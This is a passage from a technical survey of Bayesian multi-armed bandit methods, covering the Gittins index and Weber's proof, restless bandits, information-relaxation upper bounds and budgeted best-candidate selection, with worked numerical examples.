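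In this literature "optimal" often refers to power. Fitchett, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimal Phase II design with optimised stopping boundaries and response-adaptive randomisation*, extend a design that has been used in more than 50 trials at the MD Anderson cancer centre. The design chooses stopping rules that maximise power at a fixed type I error rate. Despite its name, it is not Bayes-optimal in the sense of the Bellman equation.

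All these recursions assume that each result arrives before the next patient does, which is rare in medicine. An exact solution would have to add the outstanding results to the state. Williamson (2021) instead kept the penalty design unchanged and simulated trials with fixed and random delays. The design still gave patients better outcomes than the alternatives. Williamson proposed compensating for a fixed delay by adjusting the horizon in the recursion, which leaves the number of counts at four.

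## Many slot machines, the Gittins index and upper bounds

The exact method for two treatments becomes impractical as the number of treatments grows, because there are too many belief states. In 1974, Gittins and Jones published a version of the problem that avoids this growth, so a thousand arms are hardly more difficult than one. Few people had expected this result. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) retell Peter Whittle's story of an eminent researcher who told a colleague hoping for a solution that the bandit problem was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

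The solution depends on four conditions. The arms are independent, so pulling one reveals nothing about the others. The agent pulls exactly one arm at each step. The arms it does not pull do not change, and neither do its beliefs about them. Play continues for ever, and a reward is worth a fixed fraction γ of the same reward one step earlier. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth 0.35 now, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10. An agent without discounting that expects the game to end after each pull with probability 0.1 would make the same choices.

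### A price for each arm

Gittins's idea was to compare each uncertain arm with a certain payment. Suppose the agent has one uncertain arm and can retire at any time, after which it receives λ at every step for ever. If λ is very low, it should play. If λ is very high, it should retire at once. At one value in between, the two are equally good, and that value is the arm's *Gittins index*. Let *X*ₜ be the reward at step *t*, counted from zero, and let τ be the step at which the agent retires. The index is then the λ that solves

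$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}=\max_{\tau\ge 1}\;E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t X_t+\gamma^\tau\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}\Big].$$

Yao (2006), in *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*, uses an equation of this kind as the definition. Here τ stands for a stopping rule, which may depend on the results so far but not on later ones. If we move the last term to the left, the factor (1 − γ^τ)/(1 − γ) appears there, and this is the sum of γ^*t* over the steps before retirement. Dividing by it gives a second form of the index:

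$$G=\max_{\tau\ge 1}\;\frac{E\big[\sum_{t<\tau}\gamma^t X_t\big]}{E\big[\sum_{t<\tau}\gamma^t\big]}.$$

The index is therefore the best ratio of discounted reward to discounted time that any stopping rule can achieve on the arm.

Take an arm that succeeds with unknown probability θ, a uniform prior and γ = 0.9. An agent that stops after one pull gets a ratio of 0.5. An agent that stops at the first failure makes its pull number *k* with probability 1/*k* and succeeds on it with probability 1/(*k* + 1). The discounted sums are 1.732 for reward and 2.558 for time, which gives a ratio of 0.677. The best rule stops if the first pull fails or if a failure follows a single success, but continues after one failure that follows two or more successes. Its ratio is 0.703, so an untried arm with an expected success rate of 0.5 is as attractive as a certain reward of 0.703 per step.

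| Results so far | Expected success rate | Gittins index, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| One success | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| One failure | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| One success, one failure | 0.500 | 0.635 |

As in the trial with four patients, an untried arm is a better choice than one with one success and one failure, although their expected success rates are equal. The index also rises with γ. *Gittens Index* (2019), a web page that reprints values from Gittins's 1979 paper, lists an index of 0.6211 for the uniform prior at γ = 0.75.

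The optimal policy is to compute each arm's index and pull the arm with the highest index. Since the other arms are frozen, only one index changes after each pull.

### Computing the index

The index had a reputation for being impractical, which Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, set out to correct. The method guesses a value of λ and finds out whether playing beats retiring at that value. After *s* successes and *f* failures, with *m* for the expected success rate, the advantage of playing on over retiring is

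$$D(s,f)=\max\big\{\,m-\lambda+\gamma\,[\,m\,D(s+1,f)+(1-m)\,D(s,f+1)\,],\;0\,\big\}.$$

The index is above the guess if *D* is positive at the arm's current counts, and at or below the guess otherwise. Each guess halves the interval that contains the index, so 14 guesses narrow an interval of length 1 to less than 0.0001.

The recursion has no last step to work backwards from, so Edwards cuts it off after *N* pulls and assumes that the agent learns nothing more. For a uniform prior and γ = 0.9, the error in the index is 0.008 with a cutoff of 20 pulls and 0.0001 with a cutoff of 60. At γ = 0.99 distant rewards matter much more, so the error is still 0.018 with a cutoff of 100 pulls, and reducing it to 0.00001 requires a cutoff of about 800.

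Edwards took just over four minutes to compute the index for all 5,151 belief states that an arm can reach within 100 pulls. The resulting table works for any number of arms with the same prior. Arms with normally distributed rewards are harder because their belief states form a continuum. Edwards's program took 12 seconds per number of past observations to compute their index to three decimal places for γ up to 0.99.

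### Why the highest index is optimal

Richard Weber gave a proof in 1992 that needs almost no mathematics. In it, a casino charges a fee for each pull of an arm, and the agent may leave whenever it likes. If the fee equals the arm's index, the game is fair, meaning that an agent with the best stopping rule breaks even on average.

Suppose the casino lowers an arm's fee to its index whenever the index falls below the fee, and never raises a fee. The untried arm in the table starts with a fee of 0.703. If the first pull succeeds, the index rises to 0.800 but the fee stays at 0.703, so the agent has a bargain and should keep playing. If the first pull fails, the index and the fee both fall to 0.500 and the game is fair again. Each stretch of play between fee cuts is at best a fair game, so the agent cannot profit on average. It breaks even if it never leaves an arm while the index is above the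 fee.

With several arms, the agent still cannot make a profit on average, because playing the other arms tells it nothing about a given arm and only postpones that arm's rewards. Any policy's expected discounted reward is therefore at most the expected discounted total of the fees.

The next step is to find the most the agent could pay in total fees. The fees on each arm never rise, and the order of play does not affect them, because an arm changes only when the agent pulls it. Discounting gives early payments more weight, so the agent pays the most in total by always pulling the arm with the highest current fee.

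An agent that always pulls the arm with the highest index does this. It also never abandons a bargain, because the bargain's fee was already the highest and its index is above that fee. It therefore breaks even, and its reward equals the largest total of fees that any policy could pay. No policy can earn more than it pays in fees, so none can earn more than this one.

### Boxes with an opening cost

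The same idea solves problems that do not look like slot machines. In the *Pandora's box* problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979, an agent faces closed boxes, each with a known opening cost and prize distribution. It can open as many as it likes but keeps only one prize. A box with cost *c* and random prize *v* has the index *G* that solves *E*[max(*v* − *G*, 0)] = *c*. If the agent already holds a prize worth *G*, the expected gain from opening the box equals the cost.

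Scully and Terenin give an example with an open box that holds a prize of 10 and two closed boxes that cost 1 each to open. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, and box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. A one-step rule opens box 1 first, because opening it and then stopping is worth 11, against 10.6 for box 2. But the indices are 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, so the optimal policy opens box 2 first and opens box 1 only if box 2 is empty. This is worth 11.4, while the reverse order is worth 11.3. The one-step rule loses only 0.1 here, but in other examples it can do arbitrarily worse than the optimal policy.

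### Settling on the worse arm

A discounted Bayes-optimal agent may stop learning before it knows which arm is better. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the alternative to the untried arm is a certain 0.65 per step. The untried arm's index is 0.703, so the agent tries it. With probability 1/2 the pull fails, the index drops to 0.500, and the agent switches to the certain payment. Edwards points out that it never switches back, because the certain payment gives no information that could change its choice. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives the general rule for such a choice, which is that the agent should experiment while the index is above the sure payoff and otherwise avoid the uncertain option.

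This sometimes means giving up the better arm for good. If θ is above 0.65, the first pull still fails 17.5 per cent of the time. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. Rothschild proved in 1974 that it can happen to a shop testing two prices on its customers, and Brezzi and Lai extended the result to a much wider class of arms in 2000.

Giving up on the arm after one failure is still not a mistake. A second pull has an expected reward of 0.333, which is 0.317 less than the certain payment. Even if that pull revealed θ exactly, which no real pull could do, the agent would gain an average of only 0.0143 per step by switching to the arm when θ was above 0.65. Discounted over all later steps, this gain is worth 9 × 0.0143 = 0.129, less than half of the 0.317 lost on the pull.

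With 1,000 undiscounted pulls left, the same information could be worth up to 14.3, and the agent should certainly test again.

### Very patient agents

As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more willing to explore. Russo (2019) proved in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* that, when rewards are normally distributed, an arm's Gittins index equals the γ-quantile of the agent's belief about the arm's mean, plus an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, for example, the agent thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the mean exceeds this quantile. An upper-confidence-bound rule is therefore close to optimal for a very patient agent.

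For arms that either succeed or fail, Kelly had found a simpler limit in 1981. If all arms have the same prior, and that prior meets a mild condition, the optimal policy approaches the *least-failures rule*: pull the arm with the fewest failures so far and, if there is a tie, the one among them with the most successes. The reason is that a very patient agent mainly wants to find an arm that almost never fails. Under a uniform prior, the probability density for θ near 1 is close to

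$$\frac{(s+f+1)!}{s!\,f!}\,(1-\theta)^f.$$

One more failure multiplies this density by 1 − θ, a factor so small that a modest number of extra successes cannot offset it. When two arms have the same number of failures, the one with more successes has the larger density.

The limit holds for a given set of counts, and an agent should not follow the rule forever. If the true success rates are 0.7 and 0.9, the rule equalises failures and so gives the worse arm a quarter of all pulls. In a trial of 1,200 patients, that is about 300 people and a regret of about 60 successes, compared with 2.5 for the optimal policy. The fewest-failures heuristic in Jacko's comparison avoided this by switching to greedy choices after roughly 70 patients.

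### Dropping the conditions

The index is optimal only under conditions that many real problems break.

*Correlated arms.* In the earliest paper to use the name "two-armed bandit", by Bradt and colleagues in 1956, the agent knows both success rates but not which arm has which, as Jacko notes. Suppose the rates are 0.8 and 0.2. One success on arm A raises its expected rate from 0.5 to 0.68 and lowers that of arm B from 0.5 to 0.32, although nobody has pulled B. An index computed for B alone would not reflect this change. The optimal policy in this example is the greedy rule, because both arms are equally informative and there is no reason to pull the one that looks worse. In general, though, the agent must again track a joint belief about all the arms. Scully and Terenin recommend the index as a heuristic for some problems of this kind, such as the search for the best input to an unknown function,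 but it is not guaranteed to be optimal there.

*Switching costs.* In the earlier example with two pulls and a known option worth 0.55, starting with the untried option was worth 1.108, against 1.100 for the known one. If the agent must pay 0.05 to change options, starting with the untried option is worth only 1.083, so the agent should choose the known one. An arm's value now depends on which arm the agent is currently using and how likely it is to switch away. Weber's argument fails because the agent can no longer switch for free to the arm with the highest fee. Banks and Sundaram proved in 1994 that when switching has a cost, no index that looks at each arm separately can be optimal in general.

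In 1988, Whittle gave the name *restless bandits* to problems where arms change while unplayed. One example is a machine that deteriorates while nobody inspects it. Another is the task modeled in *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* (Averbeck, 2015), which has three options and sometimes replaces an old one with a new one at random. In Averbeck's calculations, the bonus for trying a new option grows with γ and shrinks if replacements are frequent, since the agent then has less time to use what it finds.

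Whittle's solution was to give the agent a subsidy for each arm it leaves alone. The *Whittle index* of an arm is the subsidy at which pulling it and leaving it are equally good. Whittle derived this by requiring the agent to pull a fixed number of arms on average instead of at every step. The problem then splits into one problem per arm, linked by the subsidy. For arms that stay frozen unless pulled, the Whittle index equals the Gittins index.

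The Whittle index exists only if raising the subsidy never makes it worthwhile to pull an arm that the agent would have left alone at a lower subsidy, and some restless arms break this condition. Even when the index exists, the index policy is usually only approximately optimal. Whittle conjectured that it becomes optimal as the number of arms and the number of pulls per step grow in fixed proportion, and Weber and Weiss proved this in 1990 under some technical conditions. A fast exact method for all cases is very unlikely, because Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that the restless bandit problem is PSPACE-hard.

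An ordinary clinical trial also breaks the conditions, because the number of pulls is fixed. Lattimore's *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2016) shows with two arms and two rounds that an index adapted to a finite horizon can pick the wrong arm. For example, suppose arm A has a uniform prior, and arm B has a 0.35 probability of being an arm that always succeeds and otherwise never succeeds. With two pulls, the best ratio of expected reward to expected number of pulls is 0.833/1.5 = 0.556 for A and 0.7/1.35 = 0.519 for B, so the index rule starts with A, which gives an expected total reward of 1.008. Starting with B gives 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025.

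The problem is that an arm's index can fall even while the agent pulls the other arm, because fewer pulls remain. With one pull left, A's index falls to 0.5 and B's to 0.35. B's index drops three times as much as A's, so the agent should try B while there is still time to use the result. In Weber's terms, the fee on an arm now depends on when the agent pulls it.

Jacko treats the finite horizon as a restless problem, in which the number of pulls left is part of each arm's state. The Whittle index for this problem is a good approximation to the optimum, and a better one than the ordinary Gittins index, which tends to explore too little. With only two arms, the Whittle index saves little computation, because it reduces the state from four numbers to three but needs more memory for each entry. Jacko prefers it to exact recursion only from about 1,000 patients upwards. With ten arms, no exact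 method is practical. Even so, Lattimore's index tables for normally distributed rewards took about 17 hours to compute on eight processor cores.

### An upper bound from a player who sees the future

Nobody can compute the optimal value for a fixed horizon and many arms. The oracle's payoff is an upper bound, but often a loose one. In 2010 Brown, Smith and Sun published a general method for tightening the upper bound, called *information relaxation*. It lets an imaginary player see the future but subtracts a penalty from the player's payoff for using what it sees. Jiang, Al-Kanj and Powell (2017), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds*, trace the idea back to work by Haugh and Kogan in 2004.

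Min, Maglaras and Moallemi (2018), in *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties*, applied the method to bandits. Imagine that someone draws a complete scenario in advance. It contains the true success rate of each arm and the result of every pull that the agent might make: the first pull of arm A, the second pull of arm A, and so on. A *clairvoyant* knows the whole scenario before play begins and can choose the best sequence of pulls for it. At each step *t* the clairvoyant receives the reward *r*ₜ and pays a penalty *z*ₜ, which may be negative. The penalty must be fair to an honest agent, which means that its average is zero for anyone who chooses without knowledge of the future. The clairvoyant's expected total is

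$$W(z)=E\Big[\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-z_t)\Big].$$

*Weak duality* means that *W*(*z*) is never below the optimal value, for any fair penalty. The clairvoyant could ignore its foresight and follow the Bayes-optimal policy, in which case the penalties would average zero and it would earn the optimal value on average. Since it picks the best sequence in every scenario, it earns at least that much. One can estimate *W*(*z*) by drawing many scenarios, solving each one and averaging the results.

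*Strong duality* is the fact that some fair penalty makes *W*(*z*) exactly equal to the optimal value. In the notation of the Bellman equation, with *b*ₜ for the belief after *t* pulls, this ideal penalty is

$$z_t=\big[r_t-r(b_{t-1},a_t)\big]+\big[V_{T-t}(b_t)-E\,V_{T-t}(b_t)\big],$$

where *E* averages over the possible results of pull *t* given the belief before it. The left bracket removes the gain from knowing the next reward, and the right bracket removes the gain from knowing how beliefs will move. What remains of the reward is

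$$r_t-z_t=r(b_{t-1},a_t)+E\,V_{T-t}(b_t)-V_{T-t}(b_t).$$

By the Bellman equation, the sum of the first two terms is at most *V* at the previous belief with *T* − *t* + 1 pulls left. The clairvoyant's net gain at each step is thus at most the fall in *V* from one belief to the next. Since *V* is zero at the end, these falls add up to the optimal value at the start, so the clairvoyant's total net gain is at most the optimal value in every scenario.

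The ideal penalty contains the optimal value function, which is what nobody can compute. It is useful as a pattern for simpler penalties.

### From the oracle to the optimum

The simplest penalty that Min and colleagues consider is the actual reward minus the arm's true mean. Once this is subtracted, the clairvoyant earns the true mean for each pull, so it picks the best arm and stays with it, as the oracle does. *W*(*z*) is then the benchmark in the usual definition of regret.

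Each penalty also yields a policy for a real agent. At every step, the agent draws a scenario at random from its current beliefs, solves the clairvoyant's problem for that scenario, and takes the first action of the solution. With the true-mean penalty, the agent draws a possible set of success rates and pulls the arm that is best under them, which is Thompson sampling. The same penalty also produces the usual regret benchmark. The ideal penalty would give the Bayes-optimal policy.

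Min and colleagues propose three penalties in between. With the *finite-sample* penalty, a pull earns the estimate the agent would have for the arm after *T* − 1 results, the most any agent could see before its last pull. With the *running-estimate* penalty, a pull earns the agent's estimate after its earlier pulls of the arm. The *approximate-ideal* penalty replaces the unknown *V* in the ideal penalty with the oracle's value.

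In the two-pull example with a known option of 0.55, the oracle earns 1.3025, and each successive penalty tightens this bound. Under the finite-sample penalty, the untried option is worth 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, and the clairvoyant takes the better option twice, for an average of 2 × (½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55) = 1.217. Under the running-estimate penalty, the first pull of the untried option earns only 0.5. If that pull would succeed, the clairvoyant pulls the untried option twice for 1.167. Otherwise it takes the known option twice for 1.100, so the average is 1.133. The approximate-ideal penalty lowers the bound to 1.110, compared with the optimal value of 1.108.

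The next table lists these values alongside the experimental results of Min and colleagues, who used arms with uniform priors and averaged over 20,000 scenarios. The regret columns show the regret of the policy corresponding to each penalty.

| Penalty | Bound, two-pull example | Bound, 2 arms and 200 pulls | Regret, 2 arms | Bound, 10 arms and 500 pulls | Regret, 10 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
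| True mean (oracle, Thompson sampling) | 1.3025 | 133.22 | 3.45 | 454.01 | 23.59 |
| Finite-sample | 1.217 | 133.13 | 3.17 | 453.59 | 22.08 |
| Running-estimate | 1.133 | 132.32 | 2.87 | 450.20 | 19.54 |
| Approximate-ideal | 1.110 | 131.79 | 2.70 | – | – |
| Ideal (optimum) | 1.108 | 131.09 | 2.24 | – | – |

Better penalties improve both the bound and the policy, but they take more computation. With two arms, simulating one run of 200 pulls took 17 milliseconds for Thompson sampling and 29.5 seconds for the approximate-ideal policy. Computation for the approximate-ideal penalty grows as *T* to the power of the number of arms, which makes it infeasible for ten arms.

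With two arms and 200 pulls, backward recursion gives the exact optimum of 131 successes, and Thompson sampling comes close to it. Its regret is 3.45 successes, but no policy could avoid 2.24 of these, so it earns 1.21 fewer than the optimum. This gap is far smaller than any general guarantee implies. Min and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret of Thompson sampling, but in this case the bound is about 190 successes, more than the best policy earns in total.

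The best policy in both experiments, also proposed in the same paper, uses the approximate-ideal penalty to estimate a finite-horizon index for each arm. Its regret was 2.29 with two arms, almost equal to the optimum's 2.24. With ten arms it was 13.62, compared with 17.77 for a Bayesian upper-confidence-bound rule and 23.59 for Thompson sampling. The optimum is too hard to compute with ten arms, so the bounds are used in its place. The running-estimate bound is 3.8 below the oracle's, so at least 3.8 of the 13.62 is unavoidable. The other 9.8 may be a real gap in value or slack in the bound, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

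The bound makes a larger difference if some arms are much noisier than others. Min and colleagues ran 500 pulls on five arms whose means had the same prior but whose rewards had standard deviations from 0.1 to 10. One pull is enough to estimate the mean of the quietest arm well, but thousands are not enough for the noisiest. The oracle knows every mean from the start, which is a large advantage here, and it earned 585. The running-estimate bound was 547. The best policy, a variant of the index policy, earned 513, which is 88 per cent of the oracle's payoff and 94 per cent of the running-estimate bound. More than half of its regret of 72 was therefore unavoidable. The Bayesian upper-confidence-bound rule, which did reasonably well in the other two experiments, had a regret of 221, much worse than Thompson sampling's 122.

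*Improving Thompson Sampling via Information Relaxation for Budgeted Multi-armed Bandits* (Jeong and Min, 2024) extends the method to arms that cost different amounts, with a fixed budget instead of a fixed number of pulls. The oracle then picks the arm with the highest ratio of reward to cost. The matching form of Thompson sampling ignores the remaining budget, so it keeps exploring even when the agent can afford only one more pull. The policies based on better penalties explore less as the budget runs down, and they cut regret by up to 75 per cent in the experiments.

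Upper bounds can also save computing time in a search for good actions. Jiang and colleagues added them to Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures by building a decision tree. If an untested action's upper bound is below the value of an action already in the tree, the program can skip the untested action and everything that would follow from it. Jiang and colleagues proved that the search eventually finds the best first action without building the full tree. They tested it on the problem of a ride-sharing driver choosing where to go, using data from 7,000 trips in New Jersey. It searched deeper than the standard method, and its performance dropped less when the driver had many options.

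## Many candidates, a limited number of tests and one final choice

A laboratory with a thousand compounds and money for fifty tests can accept failures in most of its tests, as long as the compound it finally picks is good. In general, an agent has *n* candidates with known, independent priors and may run *T* tests, choosing each one after seeing the earlier results. It then picks one candidate, and only the quality of that pick counts.

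*Active Model Selection* (Madani, Lizotte and Greiner, 2004) studied the task as a way of choosing among predictive models or diagnostic tests. It mentions a study that had $2 million to develop a system for diagnosing subtypes of cancer. *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (Guha, 2026) gives a more recent case, in which software generates many candidate models and the budget for evaluating them is small.

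Write θᵢ for the quality of candidate *i*. After the last test the agent should pick the candidate with the highest estimate, so a policy π is worth

$$V_T(\pi)=E\Big[\max_i E(\theta_i\mid \text{results of the } T \text{ tests})\Big].$$

The oracle's value is *E*[maxᵢ θᵢ], and the difference between the two is the *simple regret*.

An agent has three flips to find a coin that often lands heads among four coins with uniform priors. Without any flips, its chosen coin has an expected heads probability of 0.5. Flipping three different coins once each yields at least one head with probability 7/8. A coin with one head has an estimate of 2/3, and if no coin lands heads, the agent picks the unflipped coin at 1/2, so this plan averages 0.646. The optimal policy keeps flipping a coin that lands heads and moves to a new coin after a tail, which averages 0.660. An oracle that knows each coin's true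 bias averages 0.8, so the optimal policy has a simple regret of 0.14.

### Why no index works

The task is a bandit in which only the reward at step *T* + 1 counts. Gittins's theorem does not apply because it requires the weight on rewards to shrink by a constant factor at each step. An example by Madani and colleagues shows that no other index gives an optimal policy either.

Suppose one flip is left. Coin 1 is untested, with an estimate of 0.5, and coin 2 has had four heads and two tails, for an estimate of 0.625. Flipping coin 2 is pointless because its estimate would stay above 0.5 even after a tail. A head on coin 1 would raise its estimate to 0.667 and change the final choice, so the agent should flip coin 1. Now add coin 3, with 16 heads and 8 tails and an estimate of 0.654. A head on either coin 1 or coin 2 would raise that coin's estimate to 0.667, enough to beat coin 3, but coin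 2 is more likely to land heads, so the agent should now flip coin 2. An index scores each coin by its own record alone, so adding a third coin cannot reverse its ranking of the other two.

Madani and colleagues still tried a version of the Gittins index, with the discount factor adjusted to the number of flips left. They compared it with several other rules, including *Biased-Robin*, which stays with a coin after a head and moves to the next after a tail, as the optimal policy does in the example. Biased-Robin extends Robbins's old rule for two coins to any number. On 30 coins with 70 flips, the Gittins rule collected the most heads during testing, 59 against 54 for Biased-Robin, but Biased-Robin picked better coins at the end. The Gittins rule explored too little for a task where heads during testing don't count.

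### Looking one test ahead

Frazier and colleagues proposed the *knowledge gradient*, one of the rules in Jacko's comparison, for this task in 2008. It tests the candidate for which one more test is expected to raise the highest estimate the most. With one test left, this is optimal by definition. As the number of tests grows without limit, the rule is also certain to find the best candidate. According to *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016), no other rule that ignores the number of tests left has both properties. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) adds that the rule's loss relative to the optimum is bounded for every number of tests in between.

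The loss can still be large when one test is too weak to change the decision. Suppose the agent must choose between a candidate of known quality 0.7 and an untested coin with a uniform prior. One head raises the coin's estimated quality only to 0.667, so a single flip cannot change the choice. Two flips both land heads a third of the time, which raises the estimate to 0.75.

| Flips of the coin | Gain in the value of the pick |
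|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.036 |
| Unlimited | 0.045 |

The knowledge gradient sees only the first row. It has no reason to flip the coin, even with ten flips to spend.

Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, explain that such failures occur because the value of an extra test can rise before it falls. An agent with many identical candidates therefore often does better by ignoring some of them. If the agent has the known 0.7 option, four untested coins and four flips, flipping each coin once is worth nothing, but flipping two of the coins twice each is worth 0.028.

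The same thing happens among coins with uniform priors once one of them has landed heads. No single further flip raises the expected highest estimate above 0.667, but two flips can raise it to 0.694. In the experiments of Madani and colleagues, the one-step rule broke such ties by flipping the first coin on the list, and it wasted many flips. They also proved that the regret of any rule that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can be arbitrarily many times the optimum's.

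*Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (Yang, Gao and Ho, 2023) shows that the rule is not asymptotically optimal either. It eventually identifies the best candidate, but not as fast as possible in the long run. The paper's improved version also looks one test ahead, but it maximises the probability of picking the best candidate instead of the expected highest estimate, and it is asymptotically optimal. The exact optimum matters most when tests are scarce, and a Bayesian calculation may not be needed at all when they are plentiful. *Bayesian Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2022) reports that Komiyama and colleagues derived a lower bound on simple regret in 2021 for tests that either succeed or fail, and gave an algorithm without a prior that matches it in the limit.

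### How hard the optimum is to compute

Madani and colleagues computed the Bayes-optimal policy by exhaustive search for up to about ten coins and ten flips. On problems of that size with identical priors, Biased-Robin came very close to optimal, as did a rule that scores each coin by what the final pick would be worth if all the remaining flips went to that coin. The formula for the number of belief states in a clinical trial also applies here. It gives 10 million states for ten candidates with different priors and ten tests, and about 3 × 10³⁷ for 30 candidates and 70 tests.

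If tests differ in cost, the problem is NP-hard. Madani and colleagues prove this by showing that a special case is the *knapsack problem*, in which one must fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. In this case, each coin has a small probability of always landing heads and otherwise never lands heads, so one flip shows which kind it is. Each coin also has its own price per flip. Maximising the chance of finding a coin that always lands heads then means choosing the best set of coins to flip within the budget.

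This argument fails when all tests cost the same, because the agent simply flips the coins most likely to be perfect. Madani and colleagues left the equal-cost case open, and Guha still describes it as open in October 2026. However, Guha and Munagala (2008), in *Sequential Design of Experiments via Linear Programming*, call the problem NP-hard even when all tests cost the same and one test reveals everything about a candidate. The earlier result behind that statement appears to concern an agent that chooses a fixed set of candidates to test before seeing any results. An agent that adapts its choices to the results faces a different problem, so Guha's 2026 paper is the safer guide.

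### A needle in a haystack

When the optimum is too hard to compute, regret against the oracle can be a very poor substitute for comparing a policy with the optimum, as an example of Guha's shows. Each of *n* candidates is perfect (θ = 1) with probability 1/*n* and otherwise worthless (θ = 0), and one test of a candidate reveals which. The oracle's value is the probability that at least one candidate is perfect, 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.632, as *n* grows.

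The best policy tests new candidates until it finds a perfect one. If all *T* tests fail, it picks an untested candidate, which is perfect with probability 1/*n*. It therefore has *T* + 1 chances:

$$\text{OPT}_T=1-\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^{T+1}.$$

With half as many tests as candidates (*n* = 2*T*), the optimal policy's expected reward approaches 1 − *e*^(−1/2), or 0.393, as the number of candidates grows. Its regret approaches *e*^(−1/2) − *e*^(−1), or 0.239, so it does not shrink to zero in larger problems. With 100 candidates and 50 tests, the oracle's expected reward is 0.634 and the optimal policy's is 0.401.

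With a million candidates and 1,000 tests, the optimal policy is worth 0.0010, since it will almost certainly find nothing. A lazy agent that tests only one candidate, and picks another at random if the test fails, is worth 0.000002.

| Policy | Value | Regret | Share of the optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.632 | 0 | – |
| Optimal, 1,000 tests | 0.0010 | 0.6311 | 100% |
| Lazy, 1 test | 0.000002 | 0.6321 | 0.2% |

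The two regrets differ by less than 0.2 per cent, yet the optimal policy is 500 times as likely to end up with a perfect candidate. Nearly all the regret comes from the shortage of tests, so it barely reflects the difference between the agents. Madani and colleagues asked for algorithms whose regret is at most a constant multiple of the optimal policy's. The lazy agent easily meets this criterion here, with a factor of 1.002.

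The share of the optimal value has a weakness too, because it depends on where the scale starts. Suppose we add 1 to every candidate's payoff, whatever its quality. The lazy agent's share jumps from 0.2 per cent to 99.9 per cent, while its regret and value gap stay the same. Measuring payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies the regret by 100 but doesn't change the share. The share is informative when zero means something, such as a laboratory ending up with no drug. The value gap, here 0.001, instead measures how much the agent lost by being lazy.

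### A bound from looser rules

Computing either the share or the value gap requires the optimal value, or at least an upper bound on it that is tighter than the oracle's. In the bandit experiments, information relaxations gave such bounds by penalising a player who sees the future. For budgeted selection, researchers usually relax the constraints on tests and picks instead.

Consider any policy and watch what it does with a single candidate *i*. It picks that candidate with some probability *q*ᵢ, tests it *w*ᵢ times on average, and earns an expected payoff *R*ᵢ from picking it. The policy picks at most one candidate and runs at most *T* tests, so the *q*ᵢ add up to at most 1 and the *w*ᵢ to at most *T*. Now keep only these two totals, and let each candidate have its own separate plan for when to test, pick or quit:

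$$\text{LP}=\max\,(R_1+\dots+R_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_1+\dots+q_n\le 1\ \text{ and }\ w_1+\dots+w_n\le T.$$

Every real policy meets these conditions, so the maximum is never below the optimal value. It may be higher, because the separate plans respect the limits only on average. They pick two candidates in some runs and none in others.

The new problem is a *linear programme*, meaning it maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Computers solve such problems quickly. The variables are the probabilities of testing and of picking each candidate in each of that candidate's own states. With 30 coins and 70 flips, each coin has 2,556 states, for a total of about 77,000 instead of 3 × 10³⁷.

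The same bound has a second form in terms of prices. Charge η for a pick and λ for a test. In a state *u* with estimate *r*ᵤ, the most that a candidate's plan can earn after paying these prices is

$$G_i(u)=\max\Big\{0,\ \ r_u-\eta,\ \ -\lambda+\sum_v p_{uv}\,G_i(v)\Big\},$$

where the options are to quit, to pick and to test, and *p*ᵤᵥ is the probability that a test moves the candidate from state *u* to state *v*. For any prices that are not negative, η + λ*T* plus the sum of the candidates' starting values *G*ᵢ is an upper bound on the optimal value. The lowest such bound equals LP.

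In the example with four coins and three flips, the best prices are 0.6 for a pick and 1/30 for a flip. At these prices no plan makes a profit. For instance, flipping a coin once and picking it after a head earns ½ × (0.667 − 0.6) − 1/30 = 0. The bound is therefore 0.6 + 3/30 = 0.700, compared with 0.660 for the optimum and 0.8 for the oracle. The bound shows, without the optimum being known, that flipping three different coins, worth 0.646, achieves at least 92 per cent of the optimum. With 100 coins the bound would still be 0.700, while the oracle's value would rise to 0.990.

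The bound works well in the needle example when tests are scarce, and badly when they are plentiful.

| Candidates | Tests | Optimal value | Linear-programming bound | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.632 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.401 | 0.505 | 0.634 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.634 | 1.000 | 0.634 |

Since both are valid upper bounds, one can always use the lower of the two.

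### Policies with a guarantee

Guha and Munagala also turn the separate plans into a real policy. They run the plans one after another, never return to a candidate they have left, and stop when a plan picks its candidate or the tests run out. Their 2008 version achieves at least a quarter of the bound, and therefore at least a quarter of the optimal value. A policy that goes back and forth between candidates can therefore be at most four times as good as the best policy that never goes back.

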